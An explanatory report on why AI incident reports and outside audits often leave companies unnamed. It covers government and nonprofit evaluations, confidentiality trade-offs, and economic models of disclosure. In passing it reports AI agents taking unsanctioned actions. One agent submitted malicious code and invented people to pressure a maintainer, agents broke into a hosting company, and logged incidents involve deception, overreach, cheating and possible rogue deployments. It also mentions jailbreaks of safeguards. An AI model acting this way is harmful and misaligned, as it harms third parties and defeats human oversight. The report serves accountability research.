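# Unnamed companies in AI incident reports and third-party audits

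## What is left out when an incident report or audit does not name the company?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, governments and independent research groups publish accounts of how AI systems fail. An incident report describes an event, such as an AI system entering a computer network without permission. An audit or evaluation gives the results of an outside examination of a model or the company that makes it. These documents often omit the company's name, part of the evidence, or both. Readers who want to buy AI systems, regulate them or sue over them have to rely on the information that remains.

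The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published findings with and without names. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public account of its two years of testing, compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model (get past its safeguards) as the other. AISI does not name either model in its summary, and explains that it did not set out to compare specific models or developers.

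In 2026 AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and this time the company's name was public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a general method for defeating the safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI had not been able to check the final version. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

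The 40-fold figure could not have led to an exchange like that. A reader cannot tell from it whether the weaker model is still in use or anyone has fixed it. The same company may even have made both models.

### Incidents, evaluators and auditors

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something its developer or user had not allowed. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not.

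AISI itself had a near miss in July 2026 while testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction) took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions and attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, though it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

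Specialists disagree about whether a near miss belongs in an official report. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues want developers to report near misses, and point out that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from systems already in use. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, reserves formal reports to government for events above a defined threshold and generally prefers voluntary exchange for near misses, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Zaheed Kara argues for mandatory reporting of near misses in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. His main example is the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI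 models. Californian officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

A third-party evaluator is an outside body that examines a developer's models or practices. Examples include AISI and METR, a nonprofit that has piloted risk assessments with five large developers and takes no payment for such work. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators usually give a model questions or staged scenarios and analyse what it does. Some look for dangerous skills, others look for bad behaviour, and others inspect a company's safety procedures.

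An evaluator is an auditor only when it checks the company against a stated standard. The two are often not clearly distinguished in public statements. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR found that outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules, so much of what people call AI auditing is evaluation by this definition.

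### What can be withheld, and from whom

The company's name is the most visible omission, but an account can also leave out the evidence or the identity of whoever came forward, and sometimes nobody publishes an account at all. Kara notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. He takes this as a sign of gaps in the official reporting systems. Readers of an unnamed finding at least know there is something to ask about, which they would not know if the event itself stayed secret.

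When a report names the company but withholds evidence, readers know whom its conclusions concern but may be unable to check them. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse. Kolt and colleagues propose that an incident report should describe the hazardous use of a model but omit its architecture, training methods and data, which competitors could exploit. Neither omission requires hiding the company's name.

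The identity of the person reporting is a separate matter. An engineer who tells a regulator about a breach may want her own name kept secret but her employer's published. When the company files the report itself, hiding the reporter also hides the company. Kolt and colleagues mean this second case when they suggest "anonymized reporting" to protect developers' reputations. They concede that it may fail, since readers can sometimes infer the developer from the kind of tests it ran.

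Sometimes a report doesn't name the company because the investigators don't know which company it is. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, publishes investigations of AI agents that it finds operating on the public internet, and its *Research* page marks two of those from October 2026 "Model and operator unknown". The label lists the model and operator separately, and a report might name two organisations because a model's developer and its operator can be different. In AISI's July test, for example, Anthropic had built Mythos 5, but AISI was running it and had chosen the settings.

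The omissions also depend on the audience, so the company concerned, a regulator and the public may receive three versions of the same finding. AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Kolt and colleagues propose that government bodies that can keep information secure receive incident reports with the developer's name, while other developers and independent experts may receive versions without it. Their proposed recipients do not include the general public.

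The table compares five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Company's name in public? | Event or finding in public? | Evidence in public? | Does a regulator know the name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public named report | Yes | Yes | Much of it | Yes |
| Redacted named report | Yes | Yes, sometimes with gaps | Part of it | Yes |
| Unnamed finding | No | Yes | Varies | Only if someone tells it |
| Confidential report to a regulator | No | No | No | Yes |
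| Aggregated annual summary | No | Only within a total | Little or none | Yes, if it compiled the summary from named reports |

Documents can mix these forms. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* consists mostly of aggregated results but includes some findings that do not name the company, such as the 40-fold gap. California's law on frontier AI combines confidential reports to the state with an anonymised annual summary for the public.

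### What accountability requires

How much an omission matters depends on what the reader could have done with the missing information. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition also applies here. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist.

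For Bovens, the consequences can be bad publicity rather than legal penalties, and they only have to be possible. Someone other than the forum can impose them. Ombudsmen and many audit chambers, for example, can expose mismanagement and recommend changes, but they usually rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible. AI evaluators are in a similar position because, as Hashim complains, developers have no obligation to listen to them. An evaluator can still contribute to accountability by giving its finding to somebody with more power, but if the finding doesn't name the company, that person won't know which company to pressure.

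Bovens also argues that transparency is not enough, because information can be open to everyone without any particular forum examining it. AISI's trends report, for example, gives the public a good deal of information about weak safeguards, but no developer has to explain itself as a result.

A forum cannot question a company without knowing which company it is. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says that accountability includes establishing the facts and "assigning causality and responsibility". Anyone who does not know the company's name cannot assign responsibility to it or question it.

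Leaving out the name changes little for the company, which usually knows that the finding concerns it and can repair the fault. But the company cannot hold itself to account. A regulator that receives the name in confidence can question, judge and penalise the company if the law gives it those powers. OpenAI, for instance, notified the European Union's authorities of the Hugging Face incident, yet Kara notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. A regulator that sees only the public version must first find out which company it describes.

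Members of the public lose the most. They learn that something went wrong, which is part of the first stage, but have nobody to question. Any judgement or consequence can fall only on the industry as a whole. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* considers the problem from a customer's side. When it was written, AISI had published detailed evaluations of two named models and tested 22 anonymised ones, and every model it tested had proved open to jailbreaking. A bank or hospital choosing a supplier could learn that all the tested models had weaknesses, but not how most of them compared.

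Whether the public counts as a forum is debatable. Bovens (2005) allows that the general public can be a forum for a public manager, though a rather "virtual" one. His 2007 definition is stricter and requires an explanation directed at a specific forum. On that reading, a company that posts an incident report on its website has informed people, but it becomes accountable only when a journalist, a committee or a court with some power over it takes up the report. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens makes a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, and accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold it to account. The companies' White House pledges show at most the virtue so far. Voluntary audits are harder to classify, because Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself.

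The Mythos 5 case shows what can happen when the company is named. On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the attack on the software project. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Readers could compare Anthropic's explanation with AISI's and ask Anthropic about it. Naming the company may not have prompted the investigation, since AISI had already said it was working on one with both developers, but it allowed the public to follow the findings.

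### The case for confidentiality and the case for naming

Supporters of confidentiality point out that developers hold much of the information that outsiders need. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. Kolt and colleagues raise the same worries and add a more troubling one, that a company obliged to disclose its test results may test less rigorously. If they are right, the public loses very little when a company is promised anonymity, because without the promise there would have been no report. Outside evaluators also have a reason for discretion, since they depend on companies for access, and a company that dislikes being named could refuse it next time. As evidence, the Forum cites an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another, which it says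 brought concrete improvements in safety and security in the first year. However, it describes none of them in detail, and it represents the companies that a naming rule would expose. Kara, who is outside the industry and wants much wider mandatory reporting, also supports some protection, and recommends trying out legal safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

Supporters of naming reply that a report has little effect on a company unless outsiders can use it. Customers can switch to a safer product, investors can reconsider the risk, and legislators can question executives only if they know which company the finding concerns. A court case also needs a defendant. Kolt and colleagues, despite their interest in anonymity, expect outside scrutiny to push less cautious developers into spending more on safety. Leaving out names also casts suspicion on careful and careless companies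 alike. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that the level of protection "varies substantially across developers". Naming has limits too. In the GPT-5.5 case, everyone knew whose safeguards had failed, and AISI still could not verify the repair. But OpenAI had to answer in public, whereas the maker of the weaker model in AISI's 40-fold comparison did not, and the maker of the stronger one got no credit.

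## How do outside evaluators report on AI companies without naming them?

An evaluator that has worked with several AI companies can publish a report on each one or combine what it learned into a single report on the industry. METR has done both. Its *Updates* page lists evaluations of named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, combines what it learned from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR names all four participants, but each company could have METR remove a non-public fact about it or print the fact without the company's name.

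METR studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Most of its income comes from donors, including the UK's AISI, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. METR refuses payment from frontier developers and donations from their employees. The companies do give it free tokens, the units they use to meter model use, and access to unreleased models. METR can use donors' money to buy tokens, but it can get access to unreleased models only from the companies.

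METR was slow to gain the right to publish its findings. Its early pilots, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, took place under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share results outside the companies. METR later asked people not to describe that work as an audit. Under some later agreements, it had to submit its evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the plan that led to the industry-wide pilot. METR would assess each company separately, then combine the results into a public judgement on whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk. METR could make that judgement without ranking the companies, so the industry-wide format alone is not evidence that they demanded anonymity.

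### From the questionnaire to the public report

The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also answered a METR questionnaire with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly AI was progressing.

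METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits, adding evidence from public sources and its own tests. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, as notice rather than for approval, and made small corrections and added some information in response to comments. The finished document is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

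Each company could stop METR from publishing information from its internal records, but had no right to approve the report and could not make METR withdraw its overall conclusion. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (sets of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust. In its summary, METR gives this conclusion for the industry and does not say whether some of the four companies were more exposed than others.

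On some points, METR could report an answer for every company. For example, all four said they did not use model designs that let an AI think in a form other than human language. Being named does not hurt a company when all of them give the same reassuring answer, so anonymity matters when the answers differ.

METR also restricts what its own staff can learn and repeat. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's rules as they stood on the second day of the assessment. Every unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company that is. Only researchers working on the evaluation can see what the model writes. METR warns staff not to confirm that it lacks access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it can access. When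 staff comment on AI companies, they may rely only on public information, so they can't reveal in an interview a fact that a company had removed from a report.

### What the companies could keep out

In a footnote to its summary, METR says it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability" and describes most of the concessions it made.

METR allowed participants a "silent exit". Until a company had approved some of its non-public information for the report, it could withdraw for any reason without the public being told. METR prepared the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then leave. The report names the four companies that stayed, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth began the process and dropped out. This weakens any inference from the results to the industry as a whole.

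The option to withdraw may also have affected the companies that stayed. If METR had refused to make a redaction, the company could have withdrawn, and the public would have lost everything METR had learned there. METR acknowledges that it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, partly because it needed good working relationships with the companies.

Participating companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a particular redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. For other redactions, it relied on a redaction statement at the start of the report, in which it declared that, except where the text notes otherwise, no participating company had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

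METR says that several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note in the text or any qualification of this statement, so a reader might wrongly infer that the companies removed very little. METR was more specific about an earlier evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Answering a question on the forum LessWrong, staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of this had affected the conclusions. Readers still had to trust him on that point, but they could consider whether such material might matter for their own purposes.

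A fact about one company might make no difference to METR's judgement of the industry but matter a great deal to that company's customers. METR could honestly leave such a fact out and still publish an unqualified statement. The statement also covers only the participating companies, so it offers no assurance about a company that had already left.

METR also tried to avoid inviting conspicuous comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This was more cautious than its usual rules, which let staff say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. In some cases, METR also left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Cutting such claims is reasonable, but readers don't know how many METR dropped, or about which companies. If flattering claims did not have to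 meet the same standard, the report could make the companies look better than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in it were true.

### The collection of 44 incidents

For the same project, METR compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases of agents taking steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR learned of the incidents in very different ways.

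| Source | Incidents | How they came to be included |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluations of models that companies shared | 18 | METR chose the most interesting cases in a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Anthropic had published them |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 | OpenAI had published them |
| Companies in the pilot | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

METR had an AI agent search public documents for incidents, and it included every case that a document described in enough detail. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are documents a developer publishes about a model's tests and behaviour. Thirteen of those involved Mythos Preview, 7 involved Opus 4.7 and 1 involved Opus 4.6. The other three public cases came from OpenAI, and none came from Google or Meta.

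The collection can't show whether Anthropic's agents are the worst behaved, even though comparing companies by their entries would make them look so by a wide margin. An incident appears among the public cases only if the company noticed it, decided to publish it and described it fully enough for METR to use. Suppose one company's agents misbehave 50 times in a year, and the company catches 40 of these cases and publishes 20. Another company's agents misbehave 200 times, but it catches only 50 and publishes 2. The first company would have ten times as many entries, although its agents misbehaved a quarter as often, because it monitored them better and was more open about the results.

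The number of incidents also depends on how much work the agents do. A company that runs a million tasks will probably see more misbehaviour than one that runs a thousand, even if its models are safer. Comparing companies fairly would require a common reporting rule, similar monitoring and some measure of total use, and METR's collection has none of these. METR does not present the collection as a comparison, and warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. METR's own 18 cases don't measure frequency either, because it picked them from more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated.

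The two anonymous cases count toward the industry's total but cannot be attributed to any company. They give some support to the argument for confidentiality, because METR might never have heard of them if it had insisted on names. However, four companies could report incidents without public embarrassment, and this added only two cases to METR's collection, compared with 21 from one company's ordinary publications. METR does not say on the page how many cases the companies held back or how hard it pressed them for more, so it is hard to tell whether they withheld incidents despite the anonymity or had little else to report.

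METR tried to avoid comparisons, but this could not protect Anthropic, because the company had already published the information under its own name. A competitor could look better in the next edition by publishing less.

### What secrecy cost the analysis

In this pilot, redaction restricted the researchers while they were still forming their conclusions, as well as limiting what the public could read. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff who worked on the report, wrote in an essay for Planned Obsolescence that METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it hoped to publish was closely connected to the risk of AI systems acting against human intentions. METR therefore had to settle the structure of its argument before designing questions to fill it in.

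This worked for dangers METR already had in mind, such as models that reason in a form people cannot read, but it left little room to discover dangers nobody had thought of. METR could not, for instance, ask a company to describe its training process in detail and follow up on whatever seemed strange. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

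The answers also took time to arrive. METR's contacts, whom Cotra praises, passed the questions up through their companies, where lawyers and communications staff looked at the replies. Cotra calls the result "a Very Official Response". Because the companies could still redact any of it, for months only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all of the evidence. Once the redactions were complete, the group could talk to more colleagues, who raised many considerations it had missed.

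Cotra's account is first-hand, though it comes from an essay arguing that nearly all AI research should be visible to outside scientists. She accepts that this would destroy valuable trade secrets and that a more limited system of third-party audits is more likely. Her complaint is hard to dismiss just because she favors more openness. An evaluator can use a redaction statement to say whether it thinks the removed facts mattered, but the statement cannot cover facts the evaluator never had a chance to ask for, or objections that arrived after most of the analysis was done.

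### Why METR accepted the terms

METR's main argument is that the concessions secured access nobody had obtained before. It says the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier external evaluations. Its *Progress Report* (2026), written for supporters, adds that this access let METR put an upper bound on the current risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR also wanted to show that an outsider could assess a whole company at regular intervals, instead of one model at release. The companies took part voluntarily, and METR needed them to agree to a process that had no established template.

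These are reasonable grounds for a first attempt, but they do not show that every concession was necessary, since nobody knows whether the four companies would have refused to join without the option to withdraw silently. METR stands by its conclusions but says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

Critics see a more lasting problem in evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess. An unnamed reader who commented on METR's summary argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator". A company that falls out with METR can keep building models, but METR would lose the access its assessments depend on, despite its independent funding. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators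 know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR's statements about its later work partly support the critics. With Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The two groups admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. OpenAI's name was public throughout, so naming a company does not remove the pressure on the evaluator.

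In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, blames the voluntary arrangement rather than METR. It argues that companies' ability to withdraw silently and their redaction rights are gaps that the US Congress could close by making such assessments compulsory. A legal duty would weaken the threat to withdraw, but evaluators and companies would still have to argue about which facts are genuine trade secrets.

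Evidence also suggests that companies need evaluators more than the critics allow. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised outside evaluators editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, although Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. Within days, METR's terms had improved. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams and has no veto over their findings. The company can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly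 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions still limited what METR could say in a November report on the company.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. The blogger Zvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, whereas such a refusal might have gone unreported in METR's pilot.

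Less established evaluators have less bargaining power. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval before they publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, has released reports independently of developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it starts in Anthropic's lowest tier.

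## How much can a reader infer from a finding with no name?

A finding that doesn't name a company can still leave few candidates. For example, each of the two incidents that companies shared anonymously with METR must have happened at one of the four participants in its pilot: Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. A reader who knows nothing else should give each company a 25 per cent chance of being the source.

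### Narrowing down the candidates

Re-identification means using other information to work out which company an unnamed finding concerns. A journalist could begin by asking the companies. In an invented example, a finding concerns exactly one of four companies, A, B, C and D. A and B deny that it concerns them, and nobody has yet asked C or D. We assume that the company concerned would falsely deny it 10 per cent of the time, and that the other three would always deny it.

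To update the probabilities, the reader multiplies each company's starting probability by the chance of hearing both denials if the finding were about that company. If it were about A, both denials would occur only if A lied, which has a 10 per cent chance. If it were about C, A and B would both be telling the truth, so both denials would be certain. The products add up to 55 per cent, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities.

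| Company concerned | Starting probability | Chance of both denials | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| B | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| C | 25% | 100% | 25% | 45.5% |
| D | 25% | 100% | 25% | 45.5% |

C and D are now almost twice as likely as before to be the company in the finding, although neither has said anything and at least one of them is innocent. If C also denies it, D's probability rises to 77 per cent. These results depend on how much the reader trusts a denial. If the company in the finding would lie half the time, two denials leave A and B at 17 per cent each and C and D at 33 per cent each. If it would always lie, all four companies stay at 25 per cent.

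One technical detail can identify the company even without any denials. If only C has built a tool named in the finding, the company is C. Vaguer details also help. Suppose a description has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the company is C, but only 10 per cent if it is any of the others. The probability that it is C then rises from 25 to 73 per cent, and to 87 per cent once A and B have denied being the company. Several details that look harmless can identify a company in combination, so a publisher has to consider them together.

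Competitors can infer more than the public because each innocent company can rule itself out. If there are four candidates, each innocent company has only three to consider, and the three innocent companies could identify the fourth by sharing what they know. Anonymity therefore protects a company least against its rivals, who may also recognise technical details that mean nothing to a customer.

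### When silence counts as bad news

In the example, an innocent company has a reason to speak up, and each one that does increases suspicion of the rest. Economists call a similar process in markets unraveling. The seller with the best product reveals its quality to stand out, the second best then has the same reason to reveal its own, and eventually only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking.

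Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the argument can work even with a single seller. His example is a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count them later. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst, the seller does best by giving the exact number.

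Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but not misstate them. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the buyer treats anything withheld as unfavourable and the salesman reveals everything that matters. It would be encouraging if this applied to AI safety, because companies with good results would publish them and readers could infer that the others had worse results.

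However, the result depends on strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists eight. The table compares them with what happens when an evaluator publishes findings about AI companies without naming them.

| Assumption | When findings are unnamed |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear dimension | Doubtful even with names: a company may have strong safeguards and weak monitoring |
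| Sellers know their own quality fully, and buyers do not | Doubtful even with names: companies can miss incidents |
| Disclosure costs nothing | Fails if a company must release confidential evidence to clear itself |
| Rival sellers do not act strategically towards one another | Fails if companies avoid denials for fear of how rivals will respond |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality | They may be willing, but cannot tell which company has improved |
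| Buyers all have the same preferences | Unlikely, with or without names |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion about sellers who stay silent | Fails if readers do not know who had something to disclose |
| Buyers know how quality varies across the market | Fails if companies with bad results can leave unnoticed |

Grossman's argument also requires the label to be on a particular seller's box. An evaluator that publishes only an overall result is like one announcing that four boxes contain 200 apples in total. Buyers will pay for 50 apples a box, so a seller with 90 is underpaid and a seller with 10 is overpaid.

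The seller with 90 apples could still publish its own count, if the terms of the assessment allow it. Dranove and Jin give several reasons it might not. One is that a company with a good result today may fear that people will expect it to publish the next result, which could be worse. Another is that disclosure can damage a whole industry. They say this is why cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others. An AI company with only a few serious incidents might similarly prefer that customers didn't think about serious incidents at all.

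Readers may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in an experiment where some participants held private information and others had to act without it. Informed participants disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they received repeated feedback. The experiment was a simple game, and professional investors may do better. But readers of AI incident reports seldom learn what a company left out, so they get little of the feedback that might make them more suspicious.

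### Companies that leave before publication

Unraveling also requires readers to notice the silence. Milgrom points out that his buyer can check both the facts and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that a more realistic model might leave the buyer unsure how many facts the salesman has, though he does not develop one. A silent exit of the kind METR allowed leaves readers similarly unsure.

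The effect on the published results can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator invites 100 companies and 30 of them have a serious problem. Half of those 30 leave after seeing their private results, and all the other companies stay. The report then covers 85 companies, of which 15, or about 18 per cent, have a serious problem, whereas the rate among the companies invited was 30 per cent. The evaluator could describe all 85 accurately and still make the industry look better than it is.

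The error arises because companies with problems leave more often than the rest. If half of the healthy companies had also left, perhaps because they were short of staff, the report would cover 50 companies, 15 of them with a serious problem, and its rate would be the correct 30 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how many companies leave and why.

Silent exit also protects the company that leaves. In the example, every company that leaves has a serious problem, so an announced exit would reveal that problem. Suppose the evaluator never invited another 100 companies, 30 of which also have a serious problem. The report then omits 115 companies, 45 of which have a serious problem. For a reader who cannot tell the two groups apart, the chance that a particular missing company has one is 39 per cent, only a little above the 30 per cent the reader would have assumed anyway.

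### Sharing the blame

Anonymity also affects whether a company fixes its problems. Suppose a company has a fault that would cost 40 to repair and, if left alone, will lead to a finding that does 100 in damage to the industry's reputation, measured in the same units. If the evaluator names the company, it bears all the damage, so it would do better to repair the fault. If the evaluator doesn't name the company and readers blame four companies equally, each bears 25. A company that considers only its own losses will then leave the fault alone, because the repair would cost more than its share of the damage. The other three companies lose a total of 75 over a fault that wasn't theirs.

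Re-identification changes this calculation if readers blame companies in proportion to their suspicion. A company that expects readers to be 45.5 per cent sure it is responsible then expects to lose 45.5, so spending 40 on the repair is worthwhile. An imperfectly anonymous finding can therefore put pressure on the responsible company. But in the example with two denials, C and D are equally suspect, so an innocent company would lose as much as the responsible one.

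*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models how groups come to share a reputation, using corruption and the quality of a firm's products as examples. Outsiders in the model see each member's past conduct only imperfectly, so they also judge a member by how the group has behaved. The group's reputation would not matter if outsiders could see individual conduct perfectly, and members would have no incentive to protect it if nobody could see individual conduct at all. An unnamed finding moves the public closer to seeing no individual conduct, although the evaluator and the company still know which company the finding is about.

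In Tirole's model, a group has some members who are always honest, some who always cheat, and opportunists who do whatever benefits them. The same group can settle into good or bad conduct. An opportunist with a clean record gets better work when people trust the group, and so has something to lose by cheating. If people distrust the group, a clean record brings little benefit, so opportunists cheat, which justifies the distrust.

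A bad reputation can also outlast the people who earned it. Tirole considers a single period in which cheating is unusually profitable and everyone who can be tempted cheats. Afterwards, outsiders suspect even newcomers, because they cannot tell who was there at the time. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers gain too little from honesty and start cheating too, and under his assumptions the group never recovers. By analogy, a run of unnamed findings could leave a careful new AI developer under suspicion for older companies' failures. The analogy is limited because Tirole's groups are large and their members come and go, whereas there are few frontier developers and each can publish information about itself.

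In another version of the model, customers cannot see which worker made a product, but the firm can sometimes find out and dismiss whoever made a bad one. Workers then take care because dismissal would mean losing their share of the firm's good reputation. An industry association could have a similar effect if it knew which member was at fault and could expel it. In the example above, the other three companies stand to lose 75, so they would be better off even if they covered the whole repair cost of 40 themselves. But the threat of expulsion works only if membership is valuable, and a company that can leave an assessment unnoticed loses very little by leaving.

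### When confidentiality leads to more repairs

The calculation so far covers only faults that the evaluator learns of. Supporters of confidentiality argue that fewer companies will come forward if they expect to be named, so the comparison has to include both the number of faults reported and the share repaired. Let N be the number of faults reported when companies are named, and f the share of those that companies repair. Let C be the number reported under a promise of anonymity, and g the share repaired. Naming leads to more repairs when N × f is greater than C × g. Confidentiality leads to more when C/N is greater than f/g, meaning that reports rise by a larger factor than the repair rate falls.

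Suppose repair costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A named company facing a loss of 100 will make every repair. If four unnamed companies share the blame, each faces a loss of 25 and will make only the quarter of repairs that cost less than that. Confidentiality then leads to more repairs only if it brings in more than four times as many reports. With ten companies sharing the blame, it would have to bring in more than ten times as many.

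However, companies also repair faults because they want their products to work or because they fear an accident. If they would repair half of the faults regardless of publicity, anonymity lowers the repair rate to 62.5 per cent (the original half, plus a quarter of the rest). Confidential reporting then needs only 1.6 times as many reports to produce the same number of repairs. If companies would repair everything they found, any increase in reports would lead to more repairs. Much of the disagreement over naming is therefore about how many faults companies would repair without publicity.

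The formula treats all faults as equally important, so it overstates the case for confidentiality if confidentiality mostly brings in reports of minor faults. It also leaves out what other companies learn from a report, a benefit that strengthens the case for confidentiality if a description of one company's fault helps several others find the same one. Making reports compulsory would not remove the problem entirely. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work that supports Kolt and colleagues' worry about less rigorous testing. For instance, a drug maker might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

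### What a publisher can do

A publisher that wants to protect a company's identity can enlarge the group of companies the finding might concern. If there are 20 equally plausible companies, each has a 5 per cent chance of being the right one. But each company's share of the blame falls from 25 to 5, which leaves even less reason to pay for a repair. Adding companies also helps only if they are real candidates. If only four of the 20 have built the kind of model involved, readers can still narrow the group to four.

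The publisher can also ask participants to agree beforehand not to confirm or deny anything. Each of four companies would then remain 25 per cent likely to be the unnamed one, provided that nothing else leaked, but innocent companies could not clear themselves.

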